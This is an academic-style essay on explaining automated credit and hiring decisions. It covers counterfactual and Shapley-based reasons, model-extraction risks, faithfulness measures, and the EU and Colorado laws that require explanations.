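Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examined this kind of conflict in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, such as SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual search, applied to a finished model. Developers who use such methods to find faults in their own model want an accurate answer. In an adversarial context, however, the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues think that most situations in which people ask for an explanation are adversarial.

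Bordt and colleagues base their argument on the ambiguity of explanations. For a realistic model, different methods give different explanations of the same decision, and so does one method with different settings. No independent fact determines which is correct. A provider can therefore choose whichever explanation is hardest to challenge, and someone who sees only the decision about her and its explanation cannot detect the choice. An auditor with full access to the model could detect more, but could also test the model directly and so would need the explanation less. They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the aims of transparency laws, and that other mechanisms would often serve those aims better.

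The conclusion is convincing when explanations are used to contest decisions, but too broad when they are used for guidance. If a lender says $60,000 would have been enough, anyone with access to the model can check that claim, however many other true statements the lender could have made. Even if a self-interested lender gives the applicant a worse route than she might have had, the route still exists. But an explanation the lender has selected may contain nothing useful to someone looking for evidence of discrimination.

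Providers' explanations can also be wrong. In the Austrian case about a telephone contract, Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information it gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. But the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford the contract. The Viennese court saw clear indications that the company's information was contrary to the facts. She noticed the conflict because she had been refused, but a false explanation that matched the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

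### What each answer reveals

Menus and interactive tools would reduce the lender's influence over what the applicant does. The third tension is that they may also give away its model:

1. To find a route that suits her, a decision subject needs several explanations, or the freedom to try out changes.
2. Every accurate answer contains some information about the model.
3. With enough answers, someone can reconstruct the model.
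4. Firms that want to keep their model secret, or to prevent gaming, will not allow this.
5. They will therefore withhold the kinds of explanation that would help people most.

On the running scorecard, three answers are enough. The lender tells the applicant that it would approve her with an income of $60,000, with five years in her job, or with an income of $45,000 and no credit in use. She doesn't know how many points the lender gives for each $1,000 of income (*a*) or each year in the job (*b*), how many it deducts for each percentage point of utilisation (*c*), or the pass mark (*T*). If she knows that the lender adds up points in this way, the letter and her own figures ($40,000, one year and 30%) give her three equations:

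60*a* + *b* − 30*c* = *T*

40*a* + 5*b* − 30*c* = *T*

45*a* + *b* = *T*

Subtracting the second from the first gives 20*a* = 4*b*, so *b* = 5*a*. Subtracting the third from the first gives 15*a* = 30*c*, so *c* = *a*/2. The third then gives *T* = 50*a*. If *a* = 2, then *b* = 10, *c* = 1 and *T* = 100, which is the lender's scorecard. Any other value of *a* gives a scorecard that makes the same decisions.

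A tool that answers only yes or no reveals slightly less at each step. If the applicant knows that the income she needs is between $40,000 and $100,000, she can find it to the nearest $1,000 in about six tries by halving the range each time.

More complex models take more answers to copy. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which Barocas and colleagues cite for this risk, reports attacks on commercial services that let customers send in data and receive predictions. The attacks copied models on services run by Amazon and BigML with several hundred to a few thousand queries, and the copies agreed almost perfectly with the originals. The services returned a confidence score with each prediction, and the attacks needed many more queries when they had only the predicted class. A counterfactual is also more informative than a yes or no,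 because it gives a point on or very near the decision boundary.

A limit on questions would protect the lender from any one applicant, but not from people who pool their answers. If 10,000 refused applicants each asked ten questions, the lender would give out 100,000 answers. Few applicants have any use for a copy of the model, so the more likely threat is a competitor or a commercial adviser who collects letters or submits false applications. The lender can make this harder by checking identities and letting people ask only about changes to their own records.

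The lender can also make its answers less precise. If it told the applicant that $65,000 would be enough, the figure would lie inside the approved region rather than on its edge, and the equations above would give the wrong scorecard. The applicant would have a margin if she fell slightly short, but she might raise her income more than she needed to before applying again.

Firms have allowed some experimentation. Barocas and colleagues mention a Credit Karma simulator that shows people how changes would affect a credit score. It covers a general score rather than one lender's decisions, so it doesn't refute the fifth step, but it does suggest that a firm may offer such a tool when it risks little by doing so.

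The table sets out what each approach would mean for the applicant in the running example.

| What the lender does | Who judges what suits her | What the lender learns about her | What she learns about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the nearest counterfactual | The lender | Nothing new | One point near the boundary |
| Collects data on her life, then sends one counterfactual | The lender | A great deal | One point near the boundary |
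| Asks what she rules out | Both | Her limits | One point, and another each time she revises her answer |
| Sends a menu | The applicant, within the menu | Nothing new | Several points |
| Lets her try out changes | The applicant | Which changes she is considering | As much as her tries allow |

An interactive tool isn't completely private either. The lender can record what an applicant tries, and if she tests the effect of halving her working hours, she reveals something about her plans.

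### European duties to explain

The Austrian judgment affects all three tensions. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them worked and why it had that result. Its main purpose is to let them express their view of the decision and contest it. However complex the model is, the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets them understand which of their data the firm used.

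These requirements limit a lender's choice of explanation. The Court was open to counterfactual explanations, but a letter that mentions only an income of $60,000 would probably not be enough on its own, because it omits that the lender also used length of employment and credit utilisation. If the company's account of its scoring differs from what it did, as the Viennese court suspected, the company must explain the difference.

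The judgment also offers a way around the problem of disclosure. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had listed the minimum the customer should receive: her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Together, these items would have given her information about other people and come close to revealing the model.

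The Court did not require the company to give her all of this. If the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, the supervisory authority or a court sees it and decides how much to pass on. An outsider can then check the explanation without the model becoming public. The third tension rests on the assumption that whoever needs to examine the model must also receive the explanation, and this procedure separates the two. But it is slow, as the customer had a final decision in her favour in 2019 and the Court answered the questions about enforcing it in 2025.

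The EU AI Act also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*, as amended in July 2026). The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

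Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require a fully automated decision, so it can help an applicant whom a loan officer turned down after consulting a score. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the Court has interpreted the GDPR broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. According to a legal commentary published by AlgoSoc, the new right may have limited practical effect because the older one already covers many of the same decisions.

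It is not entirely clear when people can start relying on Article 86. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the July amendments left unchanged when they postponed other parts of the Act. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the first three sections of Chapter III will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since August, but FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

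A lender could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can use the right until then. An applicant could answer that the legislature specified what it was postponing and left out Article 86, which refers directly to the list in Annex III. The applicant's reading fits the wording of the postponement better, but the lender's is plausible enough that a court may have to decide. The dispute matters mainly to people affected by decisions that the GDPR does not cover.

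### Colorado's two acts

Colorado came close to extending principal reasons far beyond credit. Its 2024 act on artificial intelligence, Senate Bill 24-205, required firms to give reasons when a high-risk system contributed to an unfavourable decision about a job, a home, a loan, insurance or other important matters. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

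| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The principal reason or reasons, including how far and in what way the system contributed | A plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it |
| Data | Types and sources, as part of the explanation | Types, categories and sources, on request |
| Errors | An opportunity to correct wrong data | Instructions for obtaining and correcting data, on request |
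| Review | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review and reconsideration, as far as commercially reasonable |
| Discrimination | A duty of reasonable care, supported by risk management and impact assessments | No new duty of care, but existing discrimination law still applies |

A firm has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to send the description required by the 2026 act. It could comply by writing that it refused the application and that a scoring system recommended the refusal. The applicant would not learn which features counted against her. The attorney general must adopt rules on these notices by 1 January 2027. Those rules could require more, but the statute itself no longer mentions principal reasons.

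The act uses a similar idea elsewhere. The person who reviews a decision must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the system's output. But the reviewer works for the firm or acts on its behalf, and the act does not require the firm to disclose those factors to the applicant.

Borrowers lose less from this change than other people, because federal law still entitles them to the principal reasons for a denial. A lender need not send a second notice if the federal one also meets Colorado's requirements. Someone refused a job or a flat generally has no comparable federal right to the reasons. The new act requires disclosure of the kinds and sources of data, and a way to request the data itself. This is narrower than Crosman's description, which says banks would have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan.

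Colorado also leaves firms more control over their secrets than EU law does. A firm may withhold a trade secret if it tells the applicant that it is doing so, and the act does not require it to show the secret to anyone for a ruling. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually give a firm 60 days to correct a violation first. An applicant who suspects that a firm is wrongly claiming a trade secret therefore cannot sue under the act herself.

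The act addresses one fault in many explanations by treating a price as an adverse outcome if it is materially worse than the terms for people in a similar position and likely to limit or effectively deny a person's access to a service. A borrower offered a very high rate may therefore be entitled to a notice, even though the lender approved her.

### Disclosing the method

Barocas and colleagues want the law amended so that decision makers must, at the very least, disclose how they generate their explanations. None of these laws requires that. The GDPR, as the Court interprets it, requires an account of how the firm reached its decision. Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and Colorado's act covers the system's role and data. Regulation B still lets lenders choose between two comparison groups without telling applicants which one they used.

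Disclosure would help only if it were detailed. A counterfactual search needs a distance measure, a list of the features that can change and a target. A lender with three reasonable options for each could run 27 versions of the search and truthfully describe any of them as a search for the nearest counterfactual. It would therefore have to publish its settings as well as the name of the method, and do so before it saw the results. Otherwise it could try all 27 versions on each applicant, send the most convenient answer and accurately disclose how that answer was produced. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's proposal that developers register their method in advance would prevent this.

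Individual applicants would gain little from such a register, since few could work out how the settings affected their letters. A regulator or a consumer organisation with access to the model could rerun the method and check whether the letters matched. Lenders would still have some discretion, because they can often choose among several equally accurate models and could pick the one whose explanations suited them best.

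Publishing the method can also reveal the model. If the lender squares each scaled change, the nearest version of the applicant earns about $14,400 more, has 0.72 more years in her job and uses 4.04 percentage points less of her credit. A search of this kind always changes each feature in proportion to its points multiplied by the square of its spread. Anyone who knows the spreads can therefore divide each change by the square of its spread:

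14.4 ÷ 20² = 0.036, 0.72 ÷ 2² = 0.18, 4.04 ÷ 15² = 0.018

The results are in the ratio 2:10:1, which is the ratio of the lender's points for income, employment and utilisation. A reader who knows the published method can therefore recover the scorecard from one letter, where they would otherwise need three. The distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed is much safer, because the explanation it produces changes only income. The reader learns that $60,000 is enough and that income gives the most points for its spread, but not how much the other features count. A lender that has to publish its method therefore has another reason to prefer short explanations, and a regulator could let it file the exact spreads confidentially.

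### A duty to act in the applicant's interest

To address the autonomy paradox, Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring fiduciary duties, which oblige someone in a position of trust to act in another person's best interests, as lawyers must for their clients. Barocas and colleagues see a firm that advises a refused applicant as being in a similar position, because she may be unable to work out what to do from any explanation of a complex model, and the firm may have its own interests in what she does.

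The idea comes from a wider debate about online companies. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that these companies should owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people whose personal data they collect, when those people depend on them and cannot see what they do. Part of his aim was to show that such duties could be constitutional. US law can restrict what a lawyer does with a client's secrets without violating the lawyer's freedom of speech, and Balkin thought it could treat online companies similarly.

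*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan and David Pozen, argues that a company that profits by exploiting its users' data cannot be loyal to both those users and its shareholders, to whom its directors already owe duties. A doctor's income does not depend in the same way on working against patients. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would leave harmful business models in place and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as competition law. Balkin has replied that directors must obey the law even when it reduces profits, so a legal duty to users would come first.

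Balkin's reply answers the formal objection, but the incentive remains. In the invented example of the two loans, a loyal lender would tell the applicant about the cheaper loan and expect to earn $600 less. Full loyalty would require even more. A lawyer who knew another bank would lend to the applicant at 8% would tell her to go there, but no lender could do that routinely and stay in business.

A narrower duty would be more realistic. The lender would remain free to set its prices and refuse applicants, but it could not consider its own profit when choosing between true explanations. An enforcer would need to know which alternatives the lender had considered. Colorado's act requires firms to keep records that show compliance for three years, including the version of the system they used where applicable. But the act imposes no duty of loyalty, so those records need not cover rejected explanations.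 Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR's right to an explanation imposes a duty of loyalty.

A lender that owed the applicant a duty of loyalty would still not know what she wants. It would have to ask about her limits or offer her a choice, just as a lawyer has to talk to a client, though she would have better reason to trust it with her answers.

The law could instead give the task to someone who has no stake in the loan. Huang and Grote's case worker, who helps a person query the model a limited number of times, could owe the applicant a duty of loyalty and the lender a duty of confidentiality. The applicant could then discuss her circumstances without the lender learning them, and the case worker could try many changes without passing the results to a competitor. Such help costs money, and it is hard to see who would pay for it over a telephone contract worth €10 a month. The help is more practical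 for mortgages, jobs and public benefits, where a wrong or misleading explanation can cost a person far more than an hour of advice.

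## Faithfulness to the model

An explanation that misdescribes the model would harm the applicant even if a perfectly loyal adviser passed it on. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behavior. It differs from plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Some developers add a second program to a model and train that program on explanations that people wrote. The program's explanations sound right, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They think the worst outcome could be an explanation that is convincing but false, because the judge may then act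 on grounds the model never used.

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but they can't measure faithfulness that way, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users make better decisions with this system because they trust its answers more when the highlights look sensible, even though the highlighted words had no bearing on any answer.

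Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, so that people can tell when it is faithful enough to use.

### Three measures that disagree

Most measures of faithfulness change the input and record what happens to the model's score. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega begin with three:

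Infidelity = E[(*φ* · *I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)))²]

Sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

Comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

Here *x* is the applicant's features and *s* is a score that rises with the case for the decision, in this example a refusal. Infidelity applies to feature attributions, which give each feature a number; *φ* is the list of those numbers. The tester changes the input by a random amount *I*, uses *φ* to predict the change in score, and averages the squared errors. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to an explanation that names a set of features, *R*. To remove a feature, the tester deletes it or replaces it with a neutral value. Lower is better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher for comprehensiveness.

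Suppose a lender gives each applicant 30 penalty points for a missed payment, a bankruptcy or both, and 20 for less than a year in their present job. An applicant with all three has 50 points. One explanation names his missed payment, and another names his short employment.

| Explanation | Score with only this mark | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this mark | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
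|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Short employment | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The missed payment ranks higher on sufficiency, and short employment ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. The missed payment adds more points by itself, but removing it changes nothing because the bankruptcy triggers the same penalty.

Infidelity can even rank the same two attributions differently depending on which removals the tester tries. For example, two attributions might give the missed payment, the bankruptcy and the short employment the values (0, 0, 20) and (15, 15, 20), in that order. If the tester removes one mark at a time, the score falls by 0, 0 and 20. The first attribution predicts this perfectly, so its infidelity is 0, while the second has an infidelity of (225 + 225 + 0)/3 = 150. The tester then adds a fourth trial, which removes the missed payment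 and the bankruptcy together, and the score falls by 30. The first attribution predicts no fall, so its infidelity rises to 900/4 = 225. The second predicts exactly 30, so its infidelity drops to 450/4 = 112.5.

Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four features and compare three candidate explanations of one output. Each explanation scores best on a different one of the three measures.

### What a measure has to specify

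Shanklin and colleagues write measures of faithfulness in one general form:

Faithfulness(*e*) = *A* of *ℓ*(*ω*; *s*), over comparisons *ω* drawn from *ν*

The explanation is *e*. The distribution *ν* determines which changed inputs the tester tries. The assessment *ℓ* determines which model responses count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation *A* combines the assessments into one number, usually their average. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing measures fit this form, and that each keeps its original ranking of explanations.

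| Measure | Claim it tests | Comparison | What counts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The numbers predict changes in the score | Change the input at random | A small prediction error |
| Faithfulness correlation | The numbers track changes in the score | Replace random sets of features of a fixed size | Larger totals go with larger falls |
| Comprehensiveness | The output depends on these features | Remove the named features | The score falls |
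| Area over the perturbation curve | The output depends on these features | Disturb the top-ranked features, in growing sets | The score falls quickly |
| Prediction gap on important features | The output depends on these features | Add noise to the top-ranked features | The score changes in either direction |
| Sufficiency | These features are enough | Keep only the named features | The score stays high |
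| Insertion | These features are enough | Restore the top-ranked features to a blurred image | The score recovers quickly |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | The other features don't matter | Add noise to the lower-ranked features | The score stays the same |

Faithfulness correlation aggregates by correlation, and the other seven use an average, which for comprehensiveness and sufficiency covers a single comparison.

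Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures disagree because the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete:

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim.
2. A list of features, or of numbers for features, does not settle what it claims. "Missed payment" could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment or that the missed payment was enough for a refusal.
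3. What the list claims depends on how people use it.
4. Until someone fixes a use, therefore, the question of whether the explanation is faithful has no complete answer.

Shanklin and colleagues reject two other accounts of the disagreement. They argue that each formula defines its own quantity exactly, so the measures are not imperfect instruments for the same quantity. The conflict over the missed payment, for example, involved no measurement error. They also argue that all eight measures share one standard, namely how the model's score responds to changed inputs, so the disagreement does not come from rival ideas of what faithfulness is, like those people hold about fairness.

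This reply is weaker than the first, because their general form covers only measures that use the model's scores. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to reflect a model's "reasoning process", and two models can produce identical scores through different internal steps. Someone who wants to know about those steps means something different by faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues mention this possibility and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they cover. The limit matters little for a refused applicant, because her result depends only on the score.

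### Dividing a refusal among its causes

Shanklin and colleagues test their view on a method for choosing principal reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* while working at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The lender picks a set of features that it would approve as a reference point. It then divides the difference between the applicant's score and the reference point's score among the features. The features with the largest shares become the reasons.

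On a scorecard that adds up points, each feature's share is simply the gap in points, so a comparison with the averages for just-passing applicants gives the same result as the official method. In a complex model, however, the effect of swapping one feature depends on which others the lender has already swapped. The Wells Fargo method therefore averages over every order in which it could swap them. For two features, the share of the first is

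*E*₁ = ½[*f*(*D*₁, *D*₂) − *f*(*A*₁, *D*₂)] + ½[*f*(*D*₁, *A*₂) − *f*(*A*₁, *A*₂)]

where *D* marks the declined applicant's values and *A* the approved reference values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this kind of average in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. The version with a fixed reference point is called baseline Shapley. For the applicant with three marks against him, it gives the attribution (15, 15, 20) if the reference point is a clean record. With *m* features the lender has to score 2ᵐ combinations of values, which Nair and colleagues consider practical for up to about 20 features.

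They tried the method on a neural network trained on simulated records of credit card customers, with a rule that refused anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeded 25%. Their reference point was set at the 75th percentile of each of ten features and had a predicted probability of default of 1.6%. The method divides the difference in log-odds between an applicant and the reference point among the features, where log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. One refused applicant had a predicted probability of 29.4%. The age of her credit history accounted for about 60% of the difference, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 31%.

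A second applicant, at 85.8%, had overdue accounts, which were recorded in three closely correlated features. Counted separately, these features made up 31%, 17% and 29% of the difference and would have filled three of the four lines on a typical notice. Nair and colleagues recommend treating such features as one factor. As a single factor, overdue accounts made up 76% of the difference and the age of the credit history 30%, while other factors had small negative shares.

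### Which approved applicant to compare with

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference point should lie near the standard for approval, for three reasons. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her. One of the official methods compares her with people who just passed. And Congress wanted notices to teach applicants where they had fallen short.

The Wells Fargo illustration shows how much this matters. The cutoff for approval was a 25% probability of default, or log-odds of −1.10. The first refused applicant was at −0.88, so she missed approval by 0.22. The reference point was at −4.12, so the method divided a difference of 3.24. About 93% of that difference lies between the reference point and an applicant who would only just have been approved, and has nothing to do with why she was refused.

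But many points lie near the standard. In the scorecard example, the applicant would have passed with either an income of $60,000 or five years in her job. The lender would attribute her whole shortfall to income if it compared her with someone who differs only in earning $60,000, and to employment if it compared her with someone who differs only in having five years in the job.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason. Agus Sudjianto also co-authored the Wells Fargo method. They simulated credit records, trained a gradient-boosted model on them and examined 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant with 50 randomly chosen people who had just passed, and then with the 50 just-passing people whom the model's decision trees treated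 as most similar to the applicant. The main reason differed for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which they had written themselves, changed the main reason for only about 7%.

One applicant in the simulation had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit. Compared with the random group, her payment record contributed 1.87 to the difference in log-odds and her use of credit contributed −0.07. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with them, her use of credit contributed 1.14 and her payment record 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the contributions changed unusually sharply between the two groups, and they say that choosing the group is still a policy decision.

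The explanation's purpose does help with that policy. If the applicant wants guidance, the similar group is more useful, because it shows how people with late payments still got approved. If she wants to know what the lender held against her, the similar group is misleading, because everyone in it also has late payments, the factor that counted most. A notice under Regulation B has to serve both purposes, so the law's aims rule out a distant reference point but do not determine which of these two nearby ones to use.

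An audit for discrimination needs another reference point. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) replaces a candidate's protected characteristics with those of the most favoured group instead of an average. Suppose an employer's model deducts ten points from women's scores, and half the candidates are women. Compared with the average candidate, a woman appears to lose five points and a man to gain five. Compared with men, she loses the full ten, and she needs that figure to find out whether she would have been hired as a man.

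### When two factors matter only together

The other choice Shanklin and colleagues examine is how to divide joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Overdue accounts add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of the other factors. Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and utilisation get 2 each. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list overdue accounts and credit inquiries.

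Correcting either credit history or utilisation would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of the applicant's utilisation were wrong, she would have no reason to check it.

The measures of faithfulness disagree about this notice too. All four factors together add 9.5.

| Two reasons named | Fall in score if both are removed | Score from these two alone |
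|---|---|---|
| Overdue accounts and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Overdue accounts and utilisation | 7 | 3 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley notice names the best possible pair of factors by sufficiency, because those two add the most on their own. It does worse on comprehensiveness than a notice that names overdue accounts and utilisation.

Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of removing each one. When either of two factors is enough for a penalty, as with the missed payment and the bankruptcy, that rule gives neither any weight. Dividing the 30 points equally between them at least accounts for the penalty. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons but does not specify how to treat joint effects, so a lender that uses the Shapley ranking still has to justify it.

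A lender could avoid the problem in this example by treating "a short credit history combined with high utilisation" as one reason, which would be worth 4 and come first. Nair and colleagues already group correlated features, and grouping features that interact would be a natural extension. But in a model with hundreds of overlapping interactions, the lender would have to choose the groups, and different choices would again produce different notices.

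### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

A reader who sees that income counted for ten points will probably assume that raising it would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be worthless. The result covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if a prediction's attributions add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction for a reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect.

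Suppose a model uses only income, and it gives an applicant an approval score of 60 and the reference group an average of 50. Because the method is complete, it must attribute the whole 10-point difference to income. It does so whether a small raise would increase or lower her score, because the calculation uses her score and the group's average but not the score the model would give her at a slightly different income.

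Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same difficulty arises with many features. Imagine someone who uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as that more income helps and that it hurts. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that she correctly keeps it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that she correctly rejects the first. For any complete and linear method,

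specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than chance. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant, with differences elsewhere chosen so that her feature gets the same attribution in both.

The theorem applies only to types of model flexible enough to include such pairs, which includes neural networks but not linear models. If a lender has forced its model to be monotonic, the direction of each constrained feature is already known without an attribution. The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets to see what happens in practice. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test of whether a feature should go up or down, or whether it mattered at all. Simpler methods, such as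 measuring the slope of the score at the applicant's own values, sometimes did much better on tabular data, though none was reliable.

The alternative they propose is to fix the question and then put it to the model directly. Suppose a tester wants to know whether changing one feature by up to *δ* can move the score by at least *ε*, and the score never changes by more than *L* times the change in the feature. With *n* random trials, the tester never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

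1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

For *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five trials give a 92% chance of detection. The number of trials needed grows quickly when features may act together. For ten features, a chance of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 trials, which is still feasible for a lender that can run its own model.

A Shapley-based notice can still be true. Employment may account for exactly 40 of the points that separate an applicant from people who just passed. But it doesn't follow that more time in the job would help her, which is also why SHAP-based notices often fail as guidance. The theorem therefore supports the view that an explanation can be faithful for one claim and useless for another.

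### The model and the world behind it

People also use explanations to learn about things outside the model, such as the causes of a disease or of default. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that even a faithful explanation can mislead them. Suppose that a disease depends on whether someone's blood pressure is high for their age, but is equally common at every age. Age alone does not help predict who is ill, but an accurate model still needs age to subtract its effect on blood pressure. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

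Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyzed popular explanation methods mathematically on a simple problem of this kind and found that most gave importance to the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations among the methods affected. Faithfulness tests that remove features don't expose the problem, because removing the suppressor makes the model's predictions worse.

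Haufe and colleagues blame the habit of inventing a method first and then looking for uses. They want researchers to find out what people need to know and state that need as a formal problem before designing a method. Researchers would then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known right answers before improving other qualities, such as robustness. Haufe and colleagues cite Karimi and colleagues' work on recourse as one example of a well-stated problem, because it defines which actions count and what they must achieve.

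Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement that a method give importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. This is sensible for a scientist looking for causes of disease, but it would be wrong for an adverse action notice. If a lender's model uses age of automobile only to correct another feature, the lender has still scored the automobile's age, and a notice that leaves it out could misstate the principal reasons. Haufe and colleagues expect different uses to need different definitions of a correct explanation. They accept that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what people wanted, so they recommend that specialists from several fields agree on it.

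Formal goals would make conflicts easier to see, but someone would still have to decide whether a lender's refusal notice should mainly help people improve, tell them what counted against them, or discourage discrimination.

### Whether a purpose can excuse an unfaithful explanation

Even if use determines what an explanation must claim, a lender could not justify a false explanation just by showing that it was useful. The random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagine helped people, but only because highlighted sensible words signalled a correct answer and highlighted punctuation signalled a mistake. The system could have helped users just as much by displaying "this answer is probably wrong", without falsely suggesting that certain words mattered.

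The same is true of guidance. A lender that wants to give the applicant a margin can truthfully say that an income of $65,000 would be enough, without falsely saying that she needs $65,000. Her purpose justifies leaving out detail and rounding figures, and the lender can do both without misdescribing the model.

Deterring discrimination is a harder case, because a notice can be faithful in one sense and still let the lender hide discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues trace the purpose of deterrence to the Senate's report on the 1976 amendments. Deterrence seems to require strict faithfulness, since a lender that could substitute a harmless reason for the real one would have nothing to fear.

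Suppose the penalty of 4 in the earlier example applies only to women with high utilisation. The lender refuses one such woman, whose score is 3.5 above its limit. Baseline Shapley gives 2 to her sex and 2 to her utilisation, so her notice lists overdue accounts and inquiries, which have larger shares of 3 and 2.5. Removing either one alone would not have got her the loan, but the lender would have approved a man with the same record. The notice correctly reports the largest Shapley shares, so the lender never has to mention her sex.

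Deterrence therefore needs its own measure. A tester would change each forbidden feature alone and in combination with other forbidden features, and would report any change that reversed the decision. How the tester aggregates the results matters as much as the comparison, because an average over many comparisons, or even an accurate ranking of shares, can hide the one change that would have led to approval.

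Such a test would also flag some models that use a forbidden feature to correct a bias. Suppose women score five points lower than equally able men on a badly designed entrance test, and an employer's model adds five points for women. Changing a woman's recorded sex but not her entrance test result would lower the score the model gives her, although the model has removed a disadvantage. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected characteristic to cancel its influence. Whether the law permits the correction is a separate question. A flag is a reason for a review, in which the employer can show why the model adds the five points.

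A regulator might go further and require every lender that approves women at a lower rate than men to list "sex" on the refusal notices it sends women, even if its model does not use sex. This might make lenders more careful about features that stand in for sex. But if the model did not use sex, a woman who read the notice would wrongly believe that it did. A lender that stopped using sex would also have to keep sending the same notice as long as the gap in approvals remained, so the notice would not show that it had stopped. The regulator could instead publish each lender's approval rates, which would put pressure on lenders without telling any applicant something false about her refusal.

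## Whether an explanation improves its audience's decisions

A lender's accurate explanation can leave an applicant no better off if she already knew its contents or cannot act on them. Researchers have to compare how people act with and without an explanation to find out whether it is useful. Such experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have more often measured something easier, such as the explanation's length.

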